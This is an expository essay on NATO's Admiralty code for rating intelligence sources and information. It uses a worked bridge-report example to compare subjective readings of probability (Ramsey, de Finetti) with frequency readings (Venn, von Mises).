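# Subjective and objective interpretations of probability in the evaluation of information sources

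## Source ratings and the two readings of probability

Intelligence staffs get most of their information from reports by agents, patrols and sensors. Some reports are mistaken or deliberately false, so a staff needs a short way to tell the next reader how far to trust each one. NATO uses a two-character rating for this, widely known as the Admiralty code. A letter from A to F rates the source, and a number from 1 to 6 rates the content of the report.

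A report that a bridge has been destroyed might be rated B2. The B shows that an evaluator regards the source as "usually reliable", meaning that it has done well before, though some doubt remains in this case. The 2 shows that the evaluator thinks the report is "probably true", meaning that independent confirmation cannot be guaranteed, but earlier reporting makes it likely enough.

Neither character in the rating comes with a numerical probability. A reader who wants one has to decide whether "probably" means 60% or 90%, for example, and what that number would measure. On the subjective reading, a probability is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects a statement to be true. On the frequency reading, which is an objective one, it is a relative frequency, the share of cases in a class that have a given feature. That share is a fact about the cases, whereas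 people can hold different degrees of belief in the same statement. This difference matters in intelligence work because NATO requires its reports to keep fact apart from interpretation.

### The Admiralty code

The labels below come from *STANAG 2511*, NATO's standard of January 2003 for intelligence reports.

| Letter | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source reliability | Completely reliable | Usually reliable | Fairly reliable | Not usually reliable | Unreliable | Reliability cannot be judged |

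| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information credibility | Confirmed by other sources | Probably true | Possibly true | Doubtful | Improbable | Truth cannot be judged |

The letters are based on past dealings with the source. An A goes to a "tried and trusted" source, a B to one that has succeeded before but leaves some doubt in the particular case, and a C to one that the staff has used occasionally and that supports "some degree of confidence". A source that has proved unreliable more often than not gets a D, and one that has proved unworthy of any confidence gets an E. An F goes to a source that nobody has used before. F comes last but is not the worst grade, since a new source may turn out to be excellent. A new source has no track record, meaning a count of checked reports that turned out true and false.

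The evaluator chooses the number by comparing the report with information the staff already holds. To give a 1, the evaluator must be certain that the new report and the existing information come from different sources. If their independence is in doubt, but the quantity and quality of earlier reports still make the content likely, the grade is 2. A 3 means that the report has too little confirmation for a better grade but does not conflict with the known behaviour of the target (the person or force under observation). A report that tends to conflict with that behaviour gets a 4, and one that positively contradicts earlier information or departs markedly from the established pattern gets a 5. A 6, like an F, means that the evaluator has no basis for a judgment, in this case because there is nothing to compare the report with. A report from a usually reliable source can therefore be rated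 B6 if nobody can yet judge its truth.

A catalogue entry dates the withdrawal of NATO's standard *Intelligence Reports* to 23 July 2013. The code still appeared in the February 2016 edition of *AJP-2*, NATO's general intelligence doctrine, with the same twelve labels and B2 again as the example. The July 2020 edition, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence, Counter-Intelligence and Security* (2020), is a restricted document. Researchers still study the two ratings with working analysts, including 74 in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* by Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025).

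### Two rules for the evaluator

*STANAG 2511* also contains two rules that affect what a rating can mean, both quoted in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024).

Under the fact-interpretation rule, intelligence reports transmit facts, assessments or both, and "the distinction between fact and interpretation must always be clearly indicated." The independence rule requires an evaluator to consider the two characters of a rating, reliability and credibility, "independently of each other".

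Under the independence rule, the rating of the source should not influence the rating of the information, or vice versa. NATO explained in its 2016 doctrine that a normally impeccable source is sometimes wrong, and that one true report does not make its source completely reliable. The rule also prevents double counting, though the doctrine does not mention this. If an evaluator raises the information's number because she trusts the source, the same evidence affects both that number and the source's letter, and a reader who sees two good ratings will count it twice.

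The fact-interpretation rule is harder to apply to a rating than it looks. Its wording concerns reports, so a narrow reader could take it to require only that the writer separate "the bridge is down" from "the enemy does not mean to come back this way". Icard applies it to ratings too, so that officers should separate the facts in a message from their own evaluation of it. He compares this to the distinction between descriptive and evaluative statements. He had already called the Admiralty scale "evaluative by nature" in an earlier paper, *Facts versus Interpretations in Intelligence* (2023). If every grade is evaluative, no rating states a fact. But the definitions make this hard to accept for all of them, because F differs from the other letters only in that the staff has never used the source before, which looks like a plain fact.

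### The rules of probability

Both readings use the same mathematics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) presents in the form Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933.

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, and a statement that cannot fail to be true has probability 1. The sum rule covers two statements that cannot both be true. The probability that one or the other holds is then the sum of their separate probabilities:

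P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

With a fair die, the faces 2, 4 and 6 have probability 1/6 each, so the probability of an even number is 3/6. Probabilities can be added this way only when the events can't happen together. "Odd" and "less than 4" also have probability 3/6 each, but they overlap in the faces 1 and 3, so the probability of "odd or less than 4" is 3/6 + 3/6 − 2/6 = 4/6. The most useful consequence for intelligence reports is that the probabilities of a definite report being true and being false add up to 1, since it must be one or the other and can't be both. Someone who gives 0.8 to its truth must therefore give 0.2 to its falsehood.

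Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. It is a ratio:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), as long as P(B) is greater than 0

For a fair die, the probability of a 1 given that the number is odd is 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3. The same operation underlies any statement about how likely something is given some evidence, such as rain given dark clouds.

These rules let a person work out new probabilities from old ones, but they don't determine whether a given report should start at 0.8 or 0.3, or what would make either number correct. Answering those questions requires an interpretation of probability.

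### Two readings of 0.8

Suppose an officer says that the probability that this report is true is 0.8.

On the subjective reading, an analyst who gives a report a 0.8 probability of being true is describing how strongly she believes it, on a scale where 1 is certainty. A colleague who says 0.5 is describing their own degree of belief and need not be contradicting her. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed this reading in the 1920s and 1930s, tied the number to the bets a person would accept.

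On the frequency reading, which Richard von Mises defended, someone who gives a report a 0.8 probability of being true is saying that 80% of the reports like it in the relevant respects are true. That share doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and if it is really 60%, the rating is wrong. The 0.8 describes the whole class of reports, since any single report is either true or false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes another concept of probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a statement, regardless of what anyone believes. Its example is the probability of a major earthquake in California given the seismological and geological data. This kind of probability is meant to be objective without being a frequency, and the number in the Admiralty code could arguably be interpreted this way.

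### One code, both readings

The wording of the code fits both readings, sometimes within a single grade. "Usually" describes a frequency, and the definition of D, a source unreliable more often than not, is close to a frequency threshold of one half. Yet *STANAG 2511* introduces both the letters and the numbers as indicating degrees of confidence, which is a state of the evaluator. Grade B combines past success with present doubt about the source. Grade C is harder to interpret because its definition mentions that the staff has used the source only occasionally, so a C might mean a middling record or just a short one.

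The numbers also mix facts with judgments. An evaluator gives a 1 when the information comes from two sources, and a 2 when they regard its likelihood as sufficiently established, so a 1 does not simply mean a higher probability than a 2. Samet's (1975) study for the US Army Research Institute, *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, raised the case in which a few sources confirm one another on a highly improbable item. By definition the item earns a 1, though a sensible reader might doubt it more than many items rated 2. A later draft of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* labels 1 "Completely credible", which replaces a fact about the sources with a verdict on the report.

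Samet also described what each scale is supposed to measure, with the US Army's 1971 field manual on combat intelligence as his basis. Reliability, which an evaluator judges mainly from previous experience, is an estimate of the relative frequency with which a source's reports turn out to be true. The number, which US manuals then called "accuracy", is the probability that the reported fact is true in the light of all other available information. (The older name misleads: the scale has nothing to do with whether the source passed the information on accurately.)

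The two ratings seem to divide neatly, with the letter expressing a frequency and the number a conditional probability. The number concerns one bridge and a body of evidence, with no class of past cases, so it is natural to read it as the evaluator's degree of belief or as a measure of evidential support.

The letter and the number do not divide neatly into objective and subjective probability. The letter is someone's estimate of a frequency, and the reader cares about reports the source has not yet sent. A staff could count how often reports rated 2 turn out to be true, which would give the number a frequency too. According to NATO's 2016 account, the rating rests partly on "the subjective judgment of the evaluator" and also on experience with other information from the same source.

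The phrase "all other available information" also raises a difficulty. A person estimating the probability that the bridge is down would normally consider everything she knows, including who sent the report and how well that source has done. Under the independence rule, she has to leave the source out when she chooses the number. The 2 in B2 is then something like a probability given everything except the source, and the reader has to combine it with the B, though the code has no rule for doing so. The NATO draft assigns percentages to the words in finished assessments ("likely" covers 60% to 90%) but none to the twelve grades.

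### The bridge report

Suppose that the source behind the bridge report has a file of 20 checked reports, meaning reports whose truth or falsehood the staff was later able to establish. Sixteen of them were true. The source did better on some subjects than on others:

| Subject | Checked reports | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 12 | 11 | 0.92 |
| Troop movements | 8 | 5 | 0.63 |
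| All | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |

These shares obey the rules of probability. If a clerk draws one report at random from the file, the probability that it concerns infrastructure is 12/20, and the probability that it concerns infrastructure and is true is 11/20. Dividing the second by the first gives 11/12, the conditional probability that a report is true given that it concerns infrastructure. No true report falls under both subjects, so the sum rule gives 11/20 + 5/20 = 16/20 as the probability that the drawn report is true.

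The source now reports the destruction of a bridge, and an evaluator rates the report B2. The source's file holds 16 true reports out of 20, a count that anyone with access can repeat. The evaluator judged that 16 out of 20 deserves a B, "usually reliable", although *STANAG 2511* sets no cut-off between B and C. Before counting, she had to choose between the whole file and only the 12 reports on infrastructure, where the share of true reports is higher. She also assumed that the source will do about as well this time as before. For the 2, she weighed what else the staff knows about the bridge and the forces near it, and a colleague might have chosen a 3. A commander deciding whether to send a column by another road receives only the letter and digit, although doctrine requires facts and interpretations to be kept apart. Which parts of the rating are fact, and which are the evaluator's opinion?

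## Probability as degree of belief: Ramsey and de Finetti

If the evaluator's 0.8 is a degree of belief, it describes her state of mind, and it is not obvious how a state of mind could have a number. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, proposed a way to measure it in "Truth and Probability", a paper he wrote in 1926. The paper was published in 1931, the year after his death.

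### Measuring a belief

Ramsey measured the strength of a belief by what it leads a person to do. He rejected measuring it by the strength of the feeling that goes with it, because people take the things they are surest of for granted and feel almost nothing about them. The traditional test was to offer a bet. If an analyst will pay up to 0.80, and no more, for a ticket that returns 1 if the bridge is destroyed and nothing if it isn't, her degree of belief that it is destroyed is 0.8.

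Ramsey thought this test sound in principle but inexact. An extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, some people love a gamble and others hate it, and the offer of a bet may itself change someone's opinion. He therefore extended the idea to ordinary choices. In his example, a traveller at a crossroads sets off along the road he thinks is probably right and then sees a man in a distant field who would know. The distance he will walk to ask depends on how sure he is. Say that the wrong road would cost him 60 minutes, and that he would give up 12 minutes, but no more, to find out for certain. Then:

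degree of belief that the road is right = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

A 0.2 chance of losing 60 minutes is as bad as a certain loss of 12 minutes. A commander who holds back a column while a patrol checks the bridge reveals a degree of belief through this kind of trade-off.

A person's bets reveal her degrees of belief only if the observer knows how much she cares about each outcome. An analyst betting that a bridge has been destroyed may care about the bridge itself. If her own side needs it, a prize that arrives with bad news may be worth less to her than the same prize with good news, so the price she will pay for the bet reflects both her belief and her wishes. Ramsey avoided this problem by using an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth makes no difference in itself to how much she values anything, such as that a coin in which she has no interest will land heads.

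Ramsey's procedure starts from a coin toss whose outcome doesn't matter to the person in itself. If she would rather have a week's leave than a new watch, she can be offered a choice between two bets. One gives her the leave on heads and the watch on tails, and the other gives her the watch on heads and the leave on tails. If she has no preference between the bets, her degree of belief in heads is 1/2. This step uses only her preferences, with no numbers from outside.

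The coin then provides a way to measure how much she values different outcomes. If she is indifferent between "A on heads, D on tails" and "B on heads, C on tails", the gap in value between A and B must equal the gap between C and D. Enough comparisons of this kind produce a scale of value. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, but the ratio of one gap to another is not.

With that scale the observer can go back to the bridge. Let β be the value to her of some complete state of affairs in which the bridge is destroyed, and γ the value of one in which it stands. Find an outcome of value α such that she is indifferent between having it for certain and taking the gamble that gives β if the bridge is destroyed and γ if it isn't. Ramsey's definition is:

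degree of belief that the bridge is destroyed = (α − γ) / (β − γ)

With β = 10, γ = 0 and α = 8, her degree of belief is 0.8. Her feelings about the bridge no longer distort this measurement, because β and γ already include them.

One may doubt whether anyone has a perfectly neutral proposition to start from. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* gives a later version of the theorem that doesn't require one, so this doubt doesn't rule out inferring beliefs from preferences.

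### Prices that guarantee a loss

An analyst's degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability because, if they don't, she can be led to accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Suppose she thinks 0.80 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the bridge was destroyed, and 0.30 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it was not, so she will buy or sell at those prices. If a bookmaker sells her both tickets, she pays 1.10. Exactly one ticket wins, so she gets back 1 and loses 0.10 whether or not the bridge was destroyed.

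If her prices were 0.80 and 0.10, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for 0.90, and she would have to pay out 1. Only prices that add up to 1 protect her from both manoeuvres. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Degrees of belief are coherent when no Dutch book can be made against them.

The rule for conditional probability has a similar defence, which matters here because a rating is always given in the light of something else. De Finetti represented a conditional probability as the price of a bet that the parties call off if the condition fails. Suppose the analyst sets these prices:

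- 0.50 for a ticket on "aircraft attacked the bridge last night"
- 0.30 for a ticket on "aircraft attacked it and it is destroyed"
- 0.80 for a ticket on "destroyed, given an attack", with a full refund if there was no attack

By the rule, the conditional price should be 0.30/0.50, or 0.60. The bookmaker sells her the conditional ticket for 0.80 and, at her own price of 0.40, a ticket that pays 0.80 if there is an attack. He also buys the joint ticket from her for 0.30, so her net outlay is 0.90.

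| What happened | Conditional ticket | Ticket on the attack | Joint ticket she sold | She receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, bridge destroyed | 1.00 | 0.80 | −1.00 | 0.80 |
| Attack, bridge standing | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| No attack | 0.80 (refund) | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

She again loses 0.10 in every case. The loss is 0.80 × 0.50 − 0.30, and it would be zero only if the conditional price equaled the ratio.

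Prices that obey the probability rules cannot lead to a sure loss, and without this fact the argument would prove little. If each possible outcome is weighted by its probability, the average gain on any single ticket is zero, because the price equals the probability of winning. The average gain on any finite bundle of tickets is therefore also zero, so the bundle cannot lose in every outcome.

Ramsey mentioned the cunning bettor, but he thought the fault in beliefs that break the laws of probability was that they would make a person's choices "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". The analyst's two prices illustrate this. Holding a ticket on "not destroyed" is equivalent to having 1 for certain and giving up a ticket on "destroyed", so by pricing "destroyed" at 0.80 she has in effect priced "not destroyed" at 0.20. She also prices it at 0.30, so she values the same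 thing differently depending on how it is described. Ramsey concluded that the rules of probability are rules of consistency for partial beliefs, as the rules of formal logic are for full beliefs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out that Ramsey's definition of degree of belief presupposes that belief in a statement and belief in its negation add up to 1. In the formula with α, β and γ, a gamble that gives β if the bridge is destroyed and γ if it isn't is the same as one that gives γ if the bridge isn't destroyed and β if it is, so the two fractions must sum to 1. On Ramsey's own definition, then, nobody has degrees of belief of 0.8 and 0.3 in a statement and its negation. An analyst who seems to have them has inconsistent preferences, which no pair of numbers describes.

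### Do bets distort belief?

Many philosophers have doubted whether a fact about bets can support a conclusion about beliefs. Henry Kyburg, who translated de Finetti's main early paper from French, argued in 1978 that anyone who can add will refuse the pair of tickets, whatever they believe about the bridge, because avoiding a certain loss takes only ordinary logic. People forced to post odds and accept any bet at those odds have good reason to make them coherent, but because they are forced, their odds no longer simply reflect their beliefs.

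Alan Hájek raised a different objection, which he called the Czech book. If the analyst thinks 0.80 and 0.30 are fair prices, she will sell at them as readily as she buys. A generous customer who buys both tickets from her pays 1.10 and gets back 1, so her incoherence earns her a certain gain of 0.10. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, replies that a coherent analyst can also sell to that customer. She keeps the opportunity and avoids the corresponding risk. This seems right, and it refutes the idea that incoherence is as good as coherence.

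A more stubborn difficulty is that the argument relies on what critics call the package principle, that the value of several bets together is the sum of their separate values. In Hájek's example, a stranded traveller needs two dollars for a bus ticket. A bet that pays one dollar may be worth little to the traveller, while two such bets together may be worth a great deal. De Finetti answered that the principle holds well enough in everyday affairs, where the sums do not noticeably change anyone's wealth. This is a fair answer for small stakes, but it is weak when a commander is risking a column of vehicles.

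How serious these objections are depends on the role one gives to bets. If a degree of belief is a betting price, anything that distorts the price alters the belief, and a person who refuses to bet has no degrees of belief. Berkovitz argues that de Finetti never equated belief with betting price, though some of his phrases suggest it. De Finetti worried that bets might measure belief inaccurately, which makes sense only if belief is something separate from the bets. On this view, a bet can be a poor measure without casting doubt on degrees of belief, just as a faulty thermometer casts no doubt on temperature.

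In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey also stopped reading subjective probability as a psychological quantity. He treated it instead as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, which is the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. The analyst's 0.8 can then be the number her choices must fit to be consistent, even if a psychologist could not find it in her head.

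### De Finetti's penalties

Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985), an Italian mathematician, reached the sure-loss argument independently of Ramsey. He later came to prefer a method without a bookmaker, because an analyst who suspects that either party knows more or is shrewder than the other has a reason to quote a price that isn't her real one. In this method, she writes down a number for each statement. When the truth is known, she receives a penalty equal to the square of the difference between her number and the truth, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

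The analyst with 0.80 and 0.30 pays as follows, and so does a colleague who gives 0.75 and 0.25:

| Numbers for "destroyed" and "not destroyed" | Penalty if destroyed | Penalty if standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.30 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.130 | 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.130 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 |

The colleague does better by 0.005 whichever is true. The difference is tiny, but she can be sure of it before anyone has looked at the bridge.

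Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, a lecture to statisticians, explained the general case with a drawing. The analyst's probabilities for a claim and its negation are plotted as a point. The truth is the point (1, 0) if the claim is true and (0, 1) if it is false, and the penalty is the squared distance to the truth. Coherent pairs lie on the straight line between those two points. Moving from any pair off the line perpendicularly onto it brings the analyst closer to both ends, so the penalty falls whether the claim is true or false. In Dawid's example, the analyst moves from (0.8, 0.4) to (0.7, 0.3).

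Squaring the distance also makes honesty the best policy. If her real degree of belief is p and she writes down q, the penalty she should expect on that one statement is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on what she writes, and it is smallest when q = p. An analyst who believes 0.8 and writes 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.17, compared with 0.16 if she writes 0.8. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between q and the outcome, she would minimize her expected penalty by writing 1, and she would report to the commander as certain everything she thought more likely than not.

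The penalty method can hide incoherent beliefs. Berkovitz works out what an incoherent person would report to minimise her expected penalty. If her real degrees of belief in an event and its negation were 0.8 and 0.3, she would report about 0.73 and 0.27. These add up to 1, so a staff collecting them could not tell that her beliefs were incoherent.

Penalties also give no basis for choosing between coherent opinions in advance. A third colleague who gives probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 will incur a penalty of 0.02 if the bridge is destroyed and 1.62 if it stands, while the colleague who gives 0.75 and 0.25 will incur 0.125 or 1.125. Each has the lower penalty in one case, so the comparison has to wait for the photograph.

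### "Probability does not exist"

De Finetti opened his *Theory of Probability* (1974) with the claim, in capital letters, that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". The preface, which Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist Part III* transcribes, groups objective probability with phlogiston, the cosmic ether, fairies and witches. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "Probability Does Not Exist"*, interprets de Finetti as denying only that probability is an objective property of the world. This is a better reading than the common one, that probabilities are unreal or useless, which would be an odd claim in the preface to a long textbook about them.

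He had no such doubts about events. The bridge either is destroyed or is not, whatever the evaluator or anyone else believes. The 0.8 is the evaluator's degree of belief at a particular time, given particular information. De Finetti called an expectation stated in this way a "prevision". Unlike a prediction, it does not assert "something that might turn out to be true or false" (quoted on Quotable Math, 2021, a blog of quotations).

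Suppose one officer reports that a bridge is destroyed, another gives a probability of 0.8 that it is, and a photograph then shows it standing. The first officer said something false. The second receives a penalty of 0.64 under de Finetti's scheme and may well regret her answer, but she said nothing false, because a probability of 0.8 allowed for this outcome. For the same reason, de Finetti held that no result can refute a probabilistic theory, although it may be sensible to drop one that keeps doing badly.

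De Finetti wrote that every evaluation of probability has an objective component, the evidence of known data and facts, and a subjective one, the opinion about unknown facts that a person forms on that evidence. In the bridge example, the 16 true reports out of 20 belong to the objective component. So does the fact that a different agent reported explosions near the bridge, if one did. Judging from this evidence that the source is "usually reliable" or the report "probably true" is opinion, however good the evidence. He also insisted that frequencies are used in evaluating a probability but have no place in its definition. On his view, a B rating can therefore draw on the count of true reports, but it is still an opinion about the source.

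The distinction also applies where nothing has been counted. One of Dawid's examples is Barack Obama's remark, about the operation against Osama bin Laden, that "this was still a 55/45 situation". The remark concerned one house on one occasion. For de Finetti, the number is Obama's degree of belief in that single event, so it does not depend on a class of similar houses.

De Finetti did limit probabilities to events that somebody could, at least in principle, verify. Nobody can settle a bet on an unverifiable statement, so no set of prices for it leads to a loss, and coherence does not constrain those prices. "The bridge is destroyed" is verifiable, but "The enemy would have attacked if the bridge had survived" probably is not, and intelligence reports contain many claims of that sort. De Finetti admitted that verifiability is a vague notion and comes in degrees. Still, if he was right, a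 grade of 2 on such a claim cannot express a probability even in his subjective sense. A later section considers whether his distinction between events and probabilities could justify belief scores under NATO's fact-interpretation rule.

### Coherent but absurd

An analyst looking at a clear photograph of an undamaged bridge can coherently assign a probability of 0.99 to its being destroyed and 0.01 to its not being destroyed. Because the numbers add up to 1, no bookmaker can guarantee a profit by betting against her, and no other pair of numbers is certain to earn a lower penalty for inaccuracy. Another analyst, seeing that 16 of a source's 20 reports were true, can also coherently expect the next one to be false because he thinks the source's luck must soon run out.

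Kyburg objected to subjective probability on this ground, and Hájek has described it as "licensing doxastic states that we would normally call crazy" (doxastic states are states of belief). The freedom also extends over time. De Finetti distinguished between updating an opinion and revising it. An analyst who moves from 0.8 to 0.95 on hearing a second report, in line with the conditional probability she already held, has updated and in his view keeps the same opinion. If she realises she had overlooked a detail and starts again with new numbers, she has revised. He thought people were always entitled to revise: "There is nothing of which one cannot repent!" If so, coherence constrains only the beliefs a person holds at one moment.

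Berkovitz replies that critics have confused what probabilities are with how people ought to arrive at them. De Finetti recommended that, before settling on a number, people think about every aspect of the problem, allow for possibilities they have missed, compare the situation with others, and try to find out why other people judge it differently. He warned against the laziness of supposing that a subjective number is arbitrary and so deserves no effort, and against applying a standard procedure mechanically to avoid effort. The second warning applies to rating schemes, for example when a clerk turns every score of 16 out of 20 into a B without looking at the reports.

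Dawid makes the same point by distinguishing objectivism from objectivity. De Finetti rejected objectivism, the view that probability is a feature of the external world, but he wanted objectivity, in the sense that a person's description of the world should take full account of what she knows and aim to be a good one. Dawid writes that "subjective" "does NOT mean 'anything goes'". Penalties also serve this aim, because a staff can add them up once the facts are known. Dawid notes that de Finetti accepted that one forecaster could be better than another. The analyst who gave 0.99 to the destruction of a visibly intact bridge receives a penalty of 0.98 on that statement, and if she continues like this, her total will be high.

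These replies answer the charge that de Finetti encouraged careless opinions, but they don't refute Kyburg's logical point. De Finetti said that coherence is the only universal requirement on probability evaluations, so the demand for careful reasoning is only advice, and he offered no test that could show the second analyst to be at fault before the next report comes in. Even afterwards, a bad total doesn't prove a belief wrong, since he held that no fact can do that. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, tried to supply what is missing by joining de Finetti's personal probabilities to Karl Popper's idea that a theory must be open to falsification. This is a natural addition to de Finetti's view, but he would have had to give up something to accept it.

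### Ramsey's second standard

Ramsey had already gone further than de Finetti would. He accepted that the frequency theory might suit statistics and physics, and near the end of "Truth and Probability" he asked what makes a degree of belief reasonable, as opposed to merely consistent with a person's other beliefs. He thought a single opinion could be praised or blamed only for being true or false. But people form opinions by habit, and each habit applies to many cases.

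Ramsey's example is a person who always concludes that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome. Taking the habit as given, Ramsey asked how confident the person should be each time. He answered that the best degree of belief is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. He thought this followed from the meaning of degree of belief, because he had explained a belief of degree 4/5 as one that leads a person to act in the way that would be best over five occasions if the statement were true on four of them.

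De Finetti's penalties lead to the same answer. Suppose an evaluator gives the same number, d, to every report from the source in the bridge example. Sixteen of the 20 reports were true, so her total penalty is 16(1 − d)² + 4d². This is smallest at d = 0.8, where it is 3.2. It is 3.4 at d = 0.9 and 4 at d = 1.

Ramsey's theory of belief now includes a frequency, though in a different role from the one it had for von Mises. The 0.8 is still the evaluator's degree of belief. The proportion of true reports is a fact about the source, and it measures how good her habit is. An analyst who expects reliable sources to fail next time also has a habit, and anyone can check how often it leads him to the truth. Ramsey can therefore answer Kyburg, which he could not do with coherence alone. This standard applies to both the letter and the number in the code, since writing a 2 whenever earlier reports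 make an item likely is also a habit.

Ramsey's standard doesn't determine which habit the evaluator should have. She could separate the source's reports by subject and assign a probability of 11/12 to those on infrastructure and 5/8 to those on troop movements. Her total penalty over the same 20 reports would fall from 3.2 to about 2.8. If she divided them further, by month or by weather, the total would never rise and would usually fall. It would reach zero once each report had a habit of its own, but those habits would tell her nothing about the next report.

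## Probability as frequency: a source's record

Ramsey used the share of true reports to judge an evaluator's habit of belief. On the frequency view, that share is the probability, so the source behind the bridge report, with 16 true reports out of 20, has a probability of 0.80. Supporters of this view disagree about which cases to count, and under some of their answers the source has no probability.

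### Counting the cases that happened

The simplest form of the view counts only actual cases. John Venn's *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, discusses the ratio of male to female births, which was about 106 to 100. Laplace had explained such regularities as the unfolding of each event's probability. Venn thought this explanation empty, because people knew the probability only from the birth statistics: "The probability is nothing but that proportion". By the same reasoning, the source's 0.8 probability of being right does not explain why it was right 16 times out of 20.

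Philosophers call this definition finite frequentism:

probability of A in class B = number of Bs that are A / number of Bs

Hájek (1996) gave fifteen arguments against the definition in *Mises redux — Redux*. The main ones also appear in his entry on probability in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Defining probability as the frequency in a record causes a problem when the record is short. Under this definition, a coin that nobody has tossed has no probability of landing heads, although a coin that nobody has measured still has a diameter. After one toss, the probability of heads is 0 or 1, however evenly the coin is weighted. Likewise, an untried source has no probability of being right, which fits grade F (reliability cannot be judged) well enough. But a source whose only checked report proved true has a probability of 1, and one report is too little evidence for grade A.

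The probability also changes even when the source stays the same. When the staff checks a 21st report, the share goes from 0.80 to either 17/21 (0.81) or 16/21 (0.76).

A more serious objection is that a record can be misleading. A fair coin sometimes lands heads in nine of ten tosses, and we would naturally say that those tosses gave a wrong idea of the coin. But if the probability is just the observed frequency, the tosses can't be misleading about it. Suppose a source is right 70% of the time over a very long period, and its successes are independent of one another. In a file of 20, it still has about a 24% chance of being right 16 or more times. An evaluator who defines the probability as 16/20 cannot express the worry that the source has been lucky.

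Hájek also points out that some relative frequencies are only tallies, not probabilities. He puts himself in a class with the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle on Santa Monica Beach and Mount Everest. Two of the four are under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to say that his probability of being under seven feet is 1/2. Similarly, if a source's file mixes ammunition counts, weather and café gossip, the share of its reports that are accurate might be only a tally.

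### An endless series

The mathematician Richard von Mises started from series of results, such as throws of a die. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a 1940 address to American statisticians, he described his theory as a mathematical account of mass phenomena, meaning games of chance, large populations and anything else that repeats. The share of each result in such a series varies less and less as the series grows. He therefore defined probability in an idealised endless series that meets two conditions, which he called a collective.

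- **Convergence.** As the series goes on, the share of each result approaches a fixed value, its limit.
- **Randomness.** The limit stays the same in any endless part of the series that someone picks out by a rule, provided that the rule uses only an item's position and the results before it.

The randomness condition comes from the experience of gamblers. Nobody has found a system for choosing when to bet that changes the share of wins in the long run.

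For von Mises, a source has a probability of telling the truth only if its reports form a collective, a series that is random as well as convergent. If a source endlessly repeats four true reports followed by one lie, the share of true reports approaches 0.8, so the series converges. But every fifth report is a lie, so the series is not random and the source has no probability of telling the truth. The usual multiplication rule also fails. In a collective where true reports have a probability of 0.8, two successive reports are both true with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. For this source the share is 0.60, because three of every five successive pairs contain no lie.

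Defining probability as the limit of the share of true reports in an endless series allows for a lucky record, because an agent's 20 reports are then only the start of the series, and the limit may differ from the share so far. Hájek discusses the problems with this definition in *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism*. No agent sends reports forever, so the probability has to be the limit that the share would approach if the agent did, in a war that never ended. It is doubtful that there is any fact about what that limit would be.

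Even if there were such a fact, one could not learn it from the file. A series that begins with 16 true reports out of 20 can still have a limiting frequency of 0.1. The limit also depends on the order of the items. Half of the whole numbers are even in the usual order, but if they are rearranged so that only every fourth number is even, the share falls to a quarter, though no number is left out. Reports have several natural orders, such as by the date the source wrote them or the date they arrived.

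Von Mises answered the objection that no real series is endless by pointing out that geometry uses infinite straight lines although every real line is finite. A later paper, *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* (2022), takes up Hájek's arguments and treats the endless series as an approximation. This defence is reasonable for dice, because anyone in doubt can keep throwing them until the share of each result steadies. It is harder to apply to a source with 20 reports, because nobody can obtain another thousand under the same conditions.

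### A single report

The commander wants to know about one report, but von Mises held that an event has a probability only as a member of a definite series, and that the same event can have different probabilities in different series. His best-known example is a man of forty in a group with a yearly death rate of 0.011. In a passage that Yap (2022) quotes, he called it "utter nonsense" to say that this man has a probability of 0.011 of dying within the year, because the rate describes the group.

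Von Mises also refused to apply the theory to whether Napoleon was a real person or a solar myth. He did not object to people saying "probably" about such things in conversation, just as a physicist does not object to everyday talk of a person's energy. An officer may therefore say that the bridge is probably down, but this is not probability in his sense and has no numerical value.

Critics have answered that this ignores the problem of the single case instead of solving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that von Mises understated what he was committed to. Because a collective is infinite, a million people have no probability of death either, and 20 reports have no probability of being correct. Taken strictly, his theory treats 16/20 as evidence about a probability, not as a probability.

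The digit in the code is harder to interpret as a frequency than the letter, which can at least be based on a series, the reports of one source. If a staff used all the reports it has ever rated 2 as the series for the digit, the probability would describe the staff's rating practice more than the bridge.

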